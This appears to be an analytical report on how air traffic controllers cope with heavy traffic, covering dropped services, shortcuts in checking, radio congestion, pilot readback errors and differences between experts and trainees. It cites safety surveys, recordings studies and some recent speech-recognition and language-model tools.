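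The third case involved a Boeing 767 descending through visual traffic as one sector handed it to the next. A controller told the crew about one aircraft twice, but neither controller mentioned a second one. The crew first learned of the second aircraft when the 767's collision avoidance system issued an instruction to climb immediately.

These cases suggest that controllers sometimes omit a service without deciding to, and that pilots may find out only when another aircraft appears. This matters for the order of duties, because controllers can prioritize only the duties they notice. The cases are poor evidence that controllers drop advisories to cope with heavy traffic. The bulletin attributed the first to distraction and mentioned a briefing, training or a handoff in the others, and it did not report how many aircraft the controllers were handling.

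The evidence on shortcuts is better because both the en route flight data and the merging task suggest that shortcuts become less common in heavier traffic. However, neither comes from watching working controllers turn down requests.

### Does the rule hide a shortage of controllers?

A rule that allows controllers to drop a service when they are too busy also allows it when there are too few of them. Suppose two neighboring sectors have one controller each, and each controller handles eight instrument flights every ten minutes. At 25 seconds per flight, these take 200 of the controller's 600 seconds. The remaining 400 seconds are enough to give flight following to ten visual flights at 40 seconds each, or 20 across both sectors.

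If the facility is short of staff and combines the sectors under one controller, the 16 instrument flights take 400 seconds, leaving 200 seconds, enough for five visual flights. Controller time has fallen by half, but service to visual flights has fallen by three-quarters because required work comes first and the whole cut falls on them. Separation may be as good as before, and the controller has broken no rule. These numbers are invented and ignore any change in the work of coordinating the two sectors.

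AVweb's *FAA Makes Contract Tower Hiring Path Permanent* (2026) reports an 18 percent shortage of controllers at contract towers, which the FAA funds and private companies staff. In the two-sector example, losing 18 percent of controller time would leave room for 14 visual flights instead of 20. Towers do different work from radar sectors, so this only illustrates how a moderate shortage can cause a larger loss of service.

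A shortage tends to delay airliners, because the FAA then limits the number of flights. A visual flight that needs no clearance can go ahead without flight following, and delay statistics will not include the loss of that service.

In 2021, the FAA withdrew service on part of a high-altitude route and announced in a public notice that pilots would have no radio contact with controllers there. According to IFALPA's *Operations in US Class A Airspace Without ATC Communications or ATC Surveillance*, a safety bulletin from the international federation of pilots' unions, crews had to accept responsibility for separation. The FAA considered the procedures safe enough. The American pilots' union, ALPA, disagreed and opposed further airline flights there until crews had clearer procedures and training. The union could object because the withdrawal was public, whereas many separate refusals of flight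 following give it no comparable decision to challenge.

The best argument for the rule is that controllers have to drop something when traffic exceeds what they can handle, and following a stated order of priority is safer than improvising. If every service were mandatory, a busy controller would have to break some rule, with no guidance on which. With a stated order, pilots also know which services they can't count on. Angle of Attack, a flight-training site, reprints FAA guidance that pilots should not expect advisories about all traffic, since the controller may have more important duties. Pilots who take this guidance seriously keep watching for other aircraft themselves.

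However, a declared order of priority works only if the controller has the capacity to follow it. The "giving up" mode in the merging task suggests that the order is most useful before a controller is overwhelmed.

Neither this doubt nor the staffing objection is a good reason to abolish the order. The objection is about what the agency learns over a year, and the FAA could address it without changing what a controller should do in the next five minutes, which is what the defense concerns. It could keep the rule, count how often controllers refuse or end services, and compare the counts with staffing and traffic. Radio recordings already contain every "unable". Skipped advisories would take more work to count, because auditors would have to search radar recordings for aircraft that passed close together and then check whether anyone had warned the pilots.

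## Trading thoroughness for speed in everyday control work

Leaving out a traffic advisory saves a few seconds and usually causes no harm. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel thinks that nearly all work depends on small savings like this one. He calls this idea the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off, or ETTO, and published a book about it in 2009.

### Time to think and time to do

In *The ETTO Principle*, a set of slides for air traffic managers, Hollnagel (2013) defined the trade-off as one between the resources people spend preparing an activity and those they spend doing it. He added that people and organizations "practically always" make this trade-off. Thoroughness means having time to recognize the situation and plan what to do, and efficiency means having time to carry out the plan.

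A controller who prepares too long may neglect waiting tasks and miss new events, but one who prepares too little may overlook a condition that the plan depends on, or see only the expected result. Hollnagel concludes that nobody can maximize thoroughness and speed at once, and that no activity can succeed without a minimum of each.

His slides list the reasons people give themselves for taking a shortcut, such as that something is normally fine and needs no check, that somebody else has already checked it, or that somebody else will check it later. Each reason can be sensible, but if two colleagues each rely on the other to check, neither will do it.

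Hollnagel's example from air traffic control is a first call to an aircraft approaching Frankfurt. The standard wording takes about 4.7 seconds. Controllers sometimes use a version of about 3 seconds, which leaves out the name of the radar unit and the words "identified", "cleared" and "approved". With 50 arrivals an hour and about 14 transmissions to each, saving one second per transmission would give a controller 700 seconds, or nearly 12 minutes, every hour.

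People also save time by handling information less thoroughly. In *Invisible Trade-offs and Visible Consequences* (2019), Hollnagel describes how they cope with more information than they can handle. They may begin by looking at everything less closely. If that isn't enough, they ignore some kinds of information, sort the rest more coarsely, postpone items or leave them out for good. They may also get help or, as a last resort, abandon the task. Hollnagel thinks people make small trade-offs so often that they soon stop noticing them.

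### Why the same shortcut can succeed and fail

Many accident investigators look for an error or a fault that sets the bad day apart from the good ones. In his book, *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel rejects the assumption that failures and successes have different origins. EUROCONTROL, the European organization for the safety of air navigation, made the same case in *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013). With a step from Hollnagel's slides, the argument runs as follows:

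1. Air traffic control is too complicated for anyone to describe completely, so no procedure can specify what to do in every situation.
2. Controllers therefore adjust their work to the conditions, including how much time and information they have.
3. These adjustments are approximate, because the shortage of time or information that makes them necessary also prevents controllers from working them out fully.
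4. The approximation is usually good enough. Occasionally the conditions are unusual, or several people's adjustments combine badly, and the result is a failure.
5. Successes and failures therefore have the same source, and managers who try to stop people from adjusting their work will prevent successes too.

The first premise is true of only some tasks. No manual can cover every mixture of aircraft, weather and broken equipment, but it can require controllers to look at the runway before every landing clearance. EUROCONTROL also accepts that some accidents result from failures and malfunctions, so the conclusion doesn't apply to every accident.

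A shortcut that usually works can still cause harm. Hollnagel cites a case from 1931 in which a saw operator lost a thumb while pushing a board past the blade by hand. The operator had a push stick but had worked by hand about 20 times a day for three months, more than 1,500 times, without injury. The same action had produced both the successes and the failure, and using the stick would have been safer every time.

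To learn whether a shortcut adds risk, investigators need to know how often people take it when nothing goes wrong. If they find a skipped check in 9 out of 10 incidents, for example, they could examine 1,000 uneventful cases to see how often the check was skipped in those.

| Uneventful cases with the check skipped | Incident rate with the check skipped | Incident rate with the check done |
|---|---|---|
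| 900 of 1,000 | 9 / 909 = 1.0% | 1 / 101 = 1.0% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 9 / 109 = 8.3% | 1 / 901 = 0.1% |

In both rows, people skipped the check before successes as well as failures, as Hollnagel would expect. Skipping it made no difference to the risk in the first row, but in the second it was associated with a risk about 74 times as high. Investigators who study only the ten incidents can't tell which row applies. This is a strong reason to study ordinary work, whether or not one accepts the rest of the argument.

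### A cheaper method, a dropped service and a thinner check

Hollnagel's term covers at least three kinds of adaptation, which have different consequences.

The first is a **method that takes less work** and still meets the goal. The French controllers who grouped their flight strips by altitude instead of by area could find the same conflicts with fewer comparisons.

The second is a **service openly dropped**. A controller who answers "unable" when a pilot asks for flight following does less, but the pilot knows this and can keep a better lookout.

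The third is **cutting back on a check without saying so**. Chris Henry, who directs a group that runs safety surveys in control rooms, gives an example in *Normal Operations Safety Survey (NOSS) and Threat and Error Management (TEM)*. Observers found that tower controllers did not always scan the runway before clearing aircraft to take off or land.

| | Cheaper method | Service openly dropped | Check silently thinned |
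|---|---|---|---|
| What is lost | Little or nothing | The service | A chance to catch a rare error |
| Who knows at the time | The controller | The controller and the pilot | Often nobody |
| Trace in the records | A different routine, such as another order of strips | A refusal on the radio recording | Usually none, unless an error gets through |

Reduced checking is the hardest change to detect in figures on traffic, delays and incidents, because nearly every check finds nothing wrong. Suppose a tower issues 400 takeoff and landing clearances a day, or 146,000 a year, and that once in 10,000 clearances the controller has forgotten a vehicle or aircraft on the runway. That makes about 15 cases a year. If controllers always scan the runway, they catch them all. If they skip half of the scans, they miss about seven. If pilots notice nine-tenths of those, an average of 0.73 a year become incidents.

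At that rate, 48 percent of years would pass without an incident, even though controllers skipped 73,000 scans in each of those years. The traffic figures would look as good as before or slightly better, since every skipped scan saves time.

Audits can also miss checks that controllers have cut back. In *Learning from Everyday Work*, a 2020 EUROCONTROL magazine issue, Patrick Gontar and Philipp Kurth of DFS, the German air traffic service, write that when auditors ask controllers whether they follow a process, they mostly say yes. That is usually true, but the controllers tend not to mention the exceptions. DFS therefore also holds workshops where staff can explain why a rule doesn't always fit.

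Observers can tell whether a controller has made a check only if the check is visible. France's civil aviation authority notes in *State of the art on field data collection about air traffic control normal operations* (2007) that observers cannot directly see a person's reasoning. A controller has to turn toward the window to scan a runway, but can compare two altitudes without moving.

Incidents can also lead staff to blame the wrong check. At one unit of NATS, the main British air traffic service, staff at first blamed a pattern of errors on how controllers handled flight strips. According to EUROCONTROL and the FAA's *Ensuring Safe Performance in ATC Operations* (2011), observations and discussions with the controllers showed that the errors stemmed from how they scanned the radar and the strips.

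Some shortcuts fit two of these classes. In another survey that Henry describes, tower controllers were supposed to coordinate with the departure controller before giving a departing aircraft a heading, but in about half of the observations they gave headings without doing so. This saved a call. If the departure controller expected those headings, the aircraft were as well separated as before, which would make the shortcut a more efficient method. But the call was also a check that the airspace ahead was free, and the tower controllers had dropped it without authorization.

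The air traffic service judged the practice safe and efficient and made it official in a written agreement. The tower controllers could continue as before, but everyone now knew which headings to expect. Whether a shortcut simply saves effort or makes checking less thorough can therefore depend on what other people know. Henry doesn't explain how the service established that the practice was safe. Common use would not be enough evidence, as the saw operator's 1,500 successes show.

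### What observers found in control rooms

Much of the evidence about everyday shortcuts comes from the Normal Operations Safety Survey (NOSS), the kind of survey Henry runs. A trained observer, usually a controller, sits beside a volunteer for about an hour of an ordinary shift. The observer records threats (outside events that complicate the work), errors (departures from what the organization or the controller intended), and "undesired states" (situations in which safety margins have shrunk, such as when an aircraft is climbing to the wrong altitude). The results are anonymous, and employers may not use them for discipline.

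EUROCONTROL and the FAA summarize two such studies. In Finland in 2006, six observers made 63 observations at two sites and recorded 176 errors, nearly three per observation. About half concerned communication and a third concerned procedures. In the United States, observers watched 20 controllers at the Minneapolis and Indianapolis centers for more than 230 hours and counted two errors an hour. As Hollnagel would expect, most of these errors did not lead to an undesired state, though 13 percent did. But the counts include slips of the tongue and lapses of memory, which are not trade-offs, along with deliberate shortcuts.

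In Finland, controllers often gave incomplete handover briefings to the colleagues who relieved them. This shortcut is tempting because the new controller can already see the aircraft on the display, but the display may not show a promise to a neighboring sector or a pilot's pending request. In the American study, however, handover briefings were a strength and controllers completed the checklist for them, so the shortcut is evidently avoidable.

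Coordination between controllers was another recurring problem in the early trials, according to Henry's older slides, *Normal Operations Safety Survey (NOSS)*. Controllers moved aircraft in someone else's airspace. Observers saw reportable incidents in 6 to 10 percent of observations, a high rate for sessions of about an hour, though Henry doesn't say how many of the incidents the controllers reported.

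Flight strips can mislead if controllers mark them too early or too late. If a controller writes down a new altitude before giving the clearance and is then interrupted, the strip shows an instruction that no pilot received. Henry reports on one group of sectors where the strip and the actual clearance disagreed in many incidents. Observers there also saw an unusually high number of the errors that lead to such mismatches, and they suspected that the automation contributed.

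Scanning suffered at the towers in Henry's runway example because controllers had to look down too often. Their system sent them unnecessary automated messages, and they had to sort the flight strips themselves. The air traffic service filtered out the messages, gave the sorting to an assistant and stressed scanning in refresher training. Henry does not give heavy traffic as the reason the controllers were short of time to look out.

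Alberto Rodriguez de la Flor, writing in the EUROCONTROL magazine, describes a similar problem at a tower run by ENAIRE, the Spanish air traffic service. The tower had an unusually high incident rate, which investigations had failed to reduce. Observers noticed within 30 minutes that runway scanning was poor. ENAIRE then trained the controllers to scan more automatically, and incidents fell by 80 percent the following year. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, because a tower chosen for an exceptionally bad record is likely to have a better one next time.

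The Swiss air traffic control service, skyguide, surveyed its controllers for a 2019 study by Melanie Hulliger and Matthias Reimann. The questionnaire went to all of them except those at regional airports and military units, and about 22 percent replied. Departures from procedure were most common in radio and telephone speech, areas of responsibility, noise abatement and traffic priorities. The controllers found it hardest to follow the rules in bad weather, in complex or heavy traffic, and when applying a procedure they rarely used. Some also broke rules that seemed pointless or conflicted with other rules.

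The respondents thought departing from procedures helped capacity, punctuality and fuel efficiency, but they were unsure about safety. They also judged examples from other areas of work to be more dangerous than examples from their own, perhaps because they understood their own area better or had grown used to its risks. Four-fifths of the controllers did not reply, so the survey is better evidence of what prompts shortcuts than of how common they are.

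In the Swiss answers, controllers link shortcuts to heavy traffic, but these are only their own accounts. The results that EUROCONTROL and the FAA summarize do not compare light and heavy traffic. Observation may also make controllers more careful, in which case the true number of shortcuts is higher than observers record. EUROCONTROL and the FAA expect volunteers to behave naturally because nobody is grading them, but the French authority warns that an observer always changes the situation at least a little.

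### Can the principle be wrong?

The trade-off principle seems to fit any outcome, because the same shortcut looks efficient if it works and careless if it fails. Hollnagel makes a similar complaint about investigators, who expect people to have been thorough whenever "with hindsight it was wrong to be efficient". He argues that the person made the same kind of trade-off on days when nothing went wrong, so the trade-off can't be what went wrong on the day of the failure.

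That is a fair defense of the person, but it weakens the principle as an explanation. If controllers trade thoroughness for speed on every shift, the trade-off can't explain why one shift ended in an incident. Something else must have differed on that shift, such as an unusual aircraft or a colleague who took a shortcut at the same moment. EUROCONTROL in effect accepts this, since it advises investigators to find out how the task usually goes right before they ask why it went wrong. The principle is more useful for deciding where to look than for explaining a particular incident.

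The definition also includes no measure of thoroughness. It separates preparing from doing, but a controller who glances at the radar may be both checking the last instruction and preparing the next one. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting how often controllers make one chosen check. British and Irish observers do something similar in the Day 2 Day Safety Survey, rating whether a controller always, sometimes or never uses practices such as scanning. NATS found that a unit's ratings matched its incident records almost exactly. This supports the view that incidents arise from ordinary habits, although EUROCONTROL and the FAA give no figures for the match.

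People might also use the principle to excuse poor practice. Hollnagel writes that making the trade-off is "never wrong in itself", and a controller could quote that to a supervisor who complains about skipped scans. The best reply is Hollnagel's own condition that every activity needs a minimum of thoroughness. Defenders of Safety-II add that they still care about failures. For example, *What Safety-II Isn't* says that the approach covers accidents and near misses as well as normal work.

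Skyguide's chief operating officer, Urs Lauener, takes a more practical approach by asking why controllers depart from a procedure. He distinguishes safety, capacity, personal comfort, ignorance and bad design as possible reasons. Skipping a scan for comfort in light traffic does nothing for the job, so "never wrong" is too generous as a standard of conduct, though it is easier to defend as a warning against judging a decision only by its result.

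The principle can be tested. If controllers skip scans to save time, an eye tracker should show fewer looks at the runway per clearance as traffic rises, and more again when it falls. If the same controllers skipped as many scans with five flights an hour as with forty, they would not be trading thoroughness for speed. The claim that success and failure have the same source needs a different test, which compares incidents with ordinary work. That claim would be hard to defend if the practices that preceded most incidents were almost absent from uneventful shifts.

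The Spanish tower may be a partial exception. ENAIRE traced the controllers' poor scanning to their initial training, and improved their scanning by teaching them a habit rather than giving them more time. They may never have learned to scan the runway properly, in which case they were not trading thoroughness for speed.

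## How controllers speak on a crowded radio frequency

A tower controller can scan the runway while a pilot is talking, but can't give an instruction until the pilot has finished. Everyone on a radio frequency shares one channel, and when two people transmit at once, at least one of them usually has to repeat the call. Colleagues can take over a busy controller's telephone calls and flight strips, but they can't make more room on the frequency. The radio therefore limits how many aircraft a controller can handle, even when the traffic is easy to follow.

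Each clearance takes at least two transmissions, the instruction and the readback, and any correction takes more radio time.

### How fast the frequency fills

*Empirical exploration of air traffic and human dynamics in terminal airspaces* (2017) defines communication load as the share of time that the frequency is busy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each aircraft needs six exchanges an hour and each exchange takes 10 seconds (5 for the instruction, 4 for the readback and 1 for the pause between them). Twenty aircraft would then keep the frequency busy for 20 minutes of each hour, and 40 aircraft for 40 minutes, not counting repeats or blocked calls.

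Waiting times grow faster than traffic. If calls came at random and everyone waited their turn, the average wait for a free channel would be

10 × *b* / (2 × (1 − *b*)) seconds,

where *b* is the busy share of the hour.

| Aircraft per hour | Busy share | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 2.5 s |
| 40 | 67% | 10 s |
| 50 | 83% | 25 s |
| 55 | 92% | 55 s |

A controller can put an urgent instruction ahead of routine ones, but still has to wait for whoever is speaking to finish. An aircraft at 300 knots flies almost a mile in 10 seconds and more than four miles in 55.

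Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*, analyzed 52 hours of peak-period recordings from five of the busiest approach facilities in the United States. On New York's arrival frequencies, someone began a transmission every 4.4 seconds on average. Prinzo and her coauthors reported about 76 seconds of airtime per aircraft, but this figure includes silences because they divided the total length of the recordings by the number of aircraft.

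### What a hurried controller can cut

With 40 aircraft, the controller in the example has 240 exchanges an hour, so saving a little time on each one adds up. The table shows how much time several changes would save, again using invented times.

| Change | Saved each time | Radio time saved per hour | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak a fifth faster | 0.8 s | 3 min | The pilot mishears or asks for a repeat |
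| Combine two messages into one | 5 s per pair | 10 min | The pilot forgets or confuses part of it |
| Leave out a few words | 1 s | 4 min | The pilot misunderstands a number, or the wrong pilot responds |
| Accept "roger" instead of a readback | 3 s | 12 min | The controller can't tell whether the pilot understood |
| Stop listening to readbacks | None | None | A wrong readback goes uncorrected |

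Of the four changes that save radio time, speaking faster saves the least, and repeats can easily cancel the saving. Repeating one exchange takes 10 seconds, as much time as the controller saves by speaking faster in 12 messages.

Leaving out words works as long as the pilot can fill them in. Prinzo and her coauthors point out that "3-5-0" could be a heading, an altitude or a speed unless another word makes clear which. Even the full wording doesn't always prevent confusion. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) describes an exchange in which the controller assigned a heading of 310 and a speed of 210. The pilot read back a speed of 310 and a heading of 210, and the controller did not notice.

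Shortened call signs also make it easier to confuse two flights with similar numbers on the same frequency. In 48 hours of approach control recordings, Cardosi and colleagues found seven clearances that the wrong pilot answered. The controllers caught all seven. But in 79 other cases, the pilot and controller used different call signs for the same flight, and about half of these discrepancies went uncorrected.

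Replacing readbacks with "roger" saves the most time, but the decision is partly the pilot's. Cardosi (1993), in *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, considers this often necessary on congested frequencies in very busy periods, although it removes a chance for the controller to catch an error. En route pilots gave only an acknowledgment for 6 percent of clearances. In a 1994 study for the FAA, Cardosi found that pilots talking to airport towers gave only an acknowledgment for 27 percent of messages and just clicked the microphone for another 7 percent. They usually skipped the readback when the message was short, reading back 8 percent of messages with one piece of information but 75 percent of those with five.

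Heavy traffic does not always lead to fewer readbacks. Cardosi and colleagues recorded moderate and busy periods and found that pilots fully read back 60 percent of approach control messages. About a decade later, Prinzo and her coauthors recorded only busy periods and found that 83 percent were fully read back.

A controller who stops listening to readbacks saves attention but no radio time, because the pilot still gives them. This reduced checking can't be detected unless an error gets through.

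### Pilots' errors and controllers' misses

A readback error is a pilot's incorrect repetition of an instruction. If the controller fails to correct it, researchers call that failure a hearback error. The two need to be counted separately because a controller may miss most readback errors even in a sector where pilots make few of them.

| Study | Setting | Hours | Readback errors | Errors per 100 messages | Not corrected |
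|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi, 1993 | En route | 47 | 27 | 0.8 | 3 (11%) |
| FAA, 1994 | Tower | 48 | 19 | 0.2 | 7 (37%) |
| Cardosi and colleagues, 1996 | Approach | 48 | 81 | 0.9 | 32 (40%) |
| Prinzo and colleagues, 2006 | Approach | 52 | 723 | 6.5 | 665 (92%) |

Daniel Morrow, Alfred Lee and Michelle Rodvold had also studied approach control, using 42 hours of recordings from four facilities. According to Cardosi's summary, pilots made errors in less than 1 percent of readbacks, and controllers corrected only half of those errors.

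Prinzo and colleagues found a higher error rate than the earlier studies, and much of the difference comes from what they counted as an error. Nearly two-thirds of the errors they counted were omissions, such as a pilot saying "eighty knots" for 180. Under more lenient scoring that excused many partial readbacks, the error rate fell to 1.3 percent, close to the earlier studies. In *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017) compare the figures and also note that differences in method may explain the gap.

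The scoring also inflates the share of errors that controllers missed, since they corrected less than 2 percent of the omissions and may not have thought most of them worth correcting. But when pilots substituted a wrong number, controllers still corrected only 38 of 128 errors. They missed 70 percent of these serious-sounding errors, compared with 40 percent of all errors in the 1996 study, so the scoring doesn't fully explain the difference. Heavier traffic might, but the studies also used different facilities and analysts.

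Controllers seem to catch errors more easily when they expect a particular value. In the 1996 study, they missed 3 of 14 altitude errors but 16 of 29 heading errors. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that altitudes and radio frequencies are easier to check because controllers routinely assign the same ones. If so, standard instructions help controllers notice mistakes, just as standard routes help them notice a missed turn.

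Even an attentive controller can catch one error and miss another. In one exchange from the en route recordings, the controller gave a pilot an altitude, an air pressure setting and a speed of 200 knots. The pilot read back 300 knots and then got the pressure wrong too. The controller corrected the pressure, which was the last thing the pilot had said, but not the speed.

Most uncorrected readback errors do no harm. Chen and colleagues at the American research organization MITRE estimated that American towers have one runway incursion (an unauthorized aircraft on a runway) for every 163,000 hearback errors (readback errors that the controller misses). They assumed that about 500 towers use two frequencies each, that each frequency has one readback error per hour, and that controllers miss 40 percent of these errors.

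That calculation probably understates the risk of each missed error. It assumes the same error rate all day and night, but the FAA study found only 7 hearback errors in 48 hours of moderate and busy tower traffic, or about one every seven hours. That rate implies one incursion for every 60,000 or so missed errors. The risk per error is still very small, though neither figure includes other consequences, such as an aircraft at the wrong altitude.

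### When long messages cause more errors

Prinzo and her coauthors write that controllers sometimes send longer messages so they can speak less often. In their recordings, error rates rose as messages covered more topics, such as heading, speed and altitude. The last column of the table shows the chance of at least one error if the controller instead sent each topic separately, assuming that every short message carries the same independent risk.

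| Topics | Faulty readbacks of one combined message | Chance of an error with separate messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.5% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 25.7% | 14.5% |

Longer messages had more errors, but messages with two or three topics had no more errors than would be expected if each topic were sent separately. Combining four topics looks clearly worse than sending them separately. The comparison is rough because the short messages may have covered different topics from the long ones.

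A simulator experiment by Morrow and Rodvold, which Cardosi and colleagues describe, avoids that problem. Pilots made more incorrect readbacks and asked for more clarifications after one message with four commands than after two messages with two commands each. The field recordings fit this result, since at their error rates two messages with two topics each would have about a 12 percent chance of an error, less than half the rate for one message with four topics.

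But a controller may still save time with the longer message. In the invented example, combining two messages saves 5 seconds. If this raises the chance of an error by 14 percentage points and each error takes 10 seconds to correct, corrections add an average of 1.4 seconds, which leaves a saving of 3.6 seconds. The risk that some errors will go uncorrected is therefore a stronger reason to avoid combining messages than the radio time spent on corrections.

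Long messages were also a problem in en route control. Clearances with five or more pieces of information were 4 percent of the total but accounted for 26 percent of readback errors, and Cardosi recommended a limit of four pieces for messages the pilot isn't expecting. Length had little effect at the towers, where pilots made no errors reading back messages with nine or more pieces. Cardosi's explanation is that pilots near an airport know roughly what the controller will say and may be ready to write it down.

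The approach control results are mixed. In the 1996 study, the error rate rose from 0.7 percent for one piece of information to 3.6 percent for five, but fell to 0.7 percent for six. Only two errors involved six pieces, so the drop may be due to chance. The studies also counted pieces differently, so a limit of four pieces doesn't mean the same thing in each. "Heading 250" was two pieces in the 1996 study, but "fly heading 090" was one in the en route study.

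### Software that checks readbacks

Chen and colleagues proposed a speech recognition system that would transcribe both sides of an exchange and alert the controller if the pilot's readback did not match the instruction. Deciding which differences matter is difficult. In one of the 150 exchanges they studied with ground controllers at New York's Kennedy airport, a pilot left out the direction of a turn, and the controller did not correct the omission, possibly because the rest of the readback made the route clear.

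In *SCOPE*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to compare instructions with readbacks. It classified 91 percent of exchanges correctly in a test on partly synthetic data that included unfamiliar kinds of exchange. That may not be accurate enough for a working controller, because real errors are rare. Suppose 1 percent of the 240 readbacks in the example are wrong and the software mistakes 9 percent of the correct ones for errors. The controller would then get about 21 false alarms an hour and at most two or three real ones.

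The kind of mistake the software makes also matters. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked 40 controllers how serious it would be to miss or misinterpret different kinds of information, and used the answers to score eight language models. Ordinary accuracy scores overstated the models' reliability, because a model can get most of a clearance right and still have the wrong altitude. Training one model to give more weight to critical information narrowed but did not close the gap between the two scores.

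Displays could also make long messages easier for pilots to remember. *ATCion* (2026) describes a cockpit aid that shows the controller's message as icons. Participants rated their task load on a scale from 1 to 7, averaging 3.2 with speech alone, 2.9 with text and 2.5 with icons. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the icons reduced workload.

### A tower limit of 42 busy minutes

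Radio recordings can also help estimate how many flights a controller can handle. In *How the Tower Air Traffic Controller Workload Influences the Capacity*, Di Mascio, Carrara and colleagues (2021) timed transmissions at an international airport with three runways, then simulated heavier traffic there. They considered a controller overloaded when busy for 42 minutes in an hour, or 70 percent of the time.

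A flight landing on one of the runways needed seven transmissions, which took 33 seconds in total. Di Mascio and colleagues added 2 seconds to each, based on interviews with controllers, to cover more than speaking and listening. When arrivals outnumbered departures, they added another second, because the controller has to keep reassessing the spacing. The total per landing is then

33 + 7 × (2 + 1) = 54 seconds.

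At that rate, 42 minutes is enough for 46 landings, and the researchers put the landing controller's capacity at 45 an hour. One ground controller could manage up to 60 aircraft movements an hour.

In this model, controllers run out of time to think and talk before the radio channel is full. Speech for 46 landings takes only about 25 of the 42 minutes, so the frequency would be free for more than half of the hour when the controller reached the limit.

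The 42-minute threshold comes from EUROCONTROL's method for en route sectors, which leaves the other 30 percent of the hour for recovery and tasks outside the model. Di Mascio and colleagues did not test whether tower controllers make more mistakes above this threshold. They also left out telephone calls and the work of constantly watching the runways, so it is hard to say whether the limit is too high or too low for a tower.

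The model also assumes that each transmission takes a fixed time, or slightly longer in some kinds of heavy traffic. If controllers saved one second on each of the seven transmissions, a landing would take 47 seconds and the limit would rise from 46 landings to 53. In one scenario, the ground controller had 62 minutes and 25 seconds of work in an hour, which the researchers recognized as impossible. A real controller would have to shorten messages, drop some or make aircraft wait well before that point.

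### Does heavy traffic lead to fast speech and errors?

The recordings give little evidence that controllers talk faster when they are busy, or that faster speech leads pilots to make more mistakes, although pilots often name fast speech as a cause of errors, according to Cardosi.

The analysts noted fast speech by the controller in one of the 27 en route errors. They did not find it in any readback error or request for a repeat at the towers or in approach control. But they checked for fast speech only in exchanges that had gone wrong. One case in 27 would suggest that speed does no harm if controllers spoke fast in half of all messages, but it would be a reason for concern if they did so in only one message in a thousand.

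*ATCSpeech* (2019), which describes 58.5 hours of Chinese and English recordings from towers and approach control, reports that speech was generally fast but varied greatly. It doesn't link that variation to traffic. Cardosi's three studies sampled moderate and busy periods about equally, but the reports don't give separate error rates for them.

Complex traffic could both crowd the frequency and change how controllers speak. In a 1963 experiment that Mogford and colleagues summarize, Davis, Danaher and Fischl varied the density of simulated traffic and the share of aircraft that were arriving or departing. Controllers spent more time communicating as density rose. They also communicated more when that share was 70 percent than when it was 30 percent. A sector with many arrivals or departures therefore needs more instructions, and the controller may speak faster or combine messages to fit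 them in.

Arriving pilots are also busy, which could produce errors no matter how the controller speaks. Prinzo and colleagues found that message length affected readback errors only on approach, when pilots may be working through checklists and preparing to land. Departing pilots had no significant trouble with complex messages. If long messages were enough to cause errors, they should have done so in both groups.

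The evidence that long messages cause errors is fairly good, at least for pilots who are busy or not expecting them, because Morrow and Rodvold controlled message length themselves. Whether fast speech causes errors is still unknown. Researchers could test this by giving pilots in a simulator the same messages at different speeds while keeping the rest of their work the same.

It is also unclear whether heavy traffic makes messages longer. Prinzo and her coauthors say controllers combine instructions to save time on the radio, but their recordings include no quiet periods for comparison. Sperandio's approach controllers used simpler messages as traffic rose. Both may be true, since a controller who sends every flight through the same stack has less to explain than one fitting each arrival into a line for the runway.

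Errors can in turn make a frequency busier, but only slightly at the rates Cardosi measured. En route controllers had to repeat all or part of about 5 percent of clearances, mostly because the pilot had not answered. In the example with 40 aircraft, these repeats would add at most two minutes to the 40 minutes already in use and raise the average wait from 10 seconds to about 12.

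## How experienced controllers economize differently from trainees

Qualified controllers differ in how well they cope with the same traffic. In a study published for the FAA in 1969, Buckley, O'Connor and Beebe had controllers handle identical traffic problems in a simulated Los Angeles sector. According to Mogford and colleagues' summary, the controllers differed considerably in skill, and the differences grew as traffic became denser.

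Differences in working method could produce this pattern, but so could differences in speed. In the earlier approach-control example, an individually planned arrival took 4 minutes of the controller's time and a standard approach took 2.5, with 50 minutes available in the hour. A controller who can only plan individually needs 32 minutes for eight arrivals, which is easily manageable, but 72 minutes for 18. A colleague who puts all 18 on the standard path needs 45. Similarly, a controller who takes a quarter longer over everything has time for eight individual plans but not for 12, which a faster colleague can just manage. The widening gap therefore doesn't show what the better controllers did differently.

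In the Buckley study, experience had mostly weak and statistically insignificant links with performance in the simulator. In 1967, B. B. Cobb had surveyed more than 500 en route radar controllers and found no significant relationship between experience and ratings of job performance. But over 90 percent of them had more than six years' experience, so the survey suggests only that later years of experience add little, and it doesn't measure the difference between a trainee and a qualified controller.

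### Four things experience might add

Experienced controllers may know more of the less demanding methods than trainees do. They may know the same methods but switch to them earlier, or be better at judging what they can ignore. Or they may do everything faster. Sperandio found that experienced controllers did switch earlier, but that could be because they knew the less demanding method better.

A simulation could distinguish between these possibilities by having trainees and experts work the same sector as traffic rises, first unaided and then with one kind of help at a time.

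| What experience may add | Help that should narrow the gap |
|---|---|
| More cheap methods | Teach both groups a cheaper method beforehand |
| Earlier switching | Tell them when to switch to a method they already know |
| Better judgment of what to ignore | Highlight the aircraft that matter |
| Faster execution | Provide an assistant to enter data and make telephone calls |

If highlighting the important aircraft brings the trainees much closer to the experts, for example, then the trainees' main difficulty was knowing where to look. Several kinds of help might narrow the gap, since experts can have all four advantages at once. The experts should also work a sector they have never seen, to show how much of their advantage depends on local knowledge.

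### Why experts act on conflicts that would never happen

Studies of how controllers judge whether two aircraft will come too close provide some evidence on what experts ignore. In 1981, André Bisseret reported that trainees told conflicts from non-conflicts more accurately than experts. *Modelling the Human Air Traffic Controller, Part 1* (Loft, Bolland and colleagues, 2007) reports that only 30 percent of the pairs on which experts acted would have lost separation. On average, controllers wanted about ten miles between two aircraft, twice the minimum, before calling the pair safe. Vertically, they wanted about 3,000 feet.

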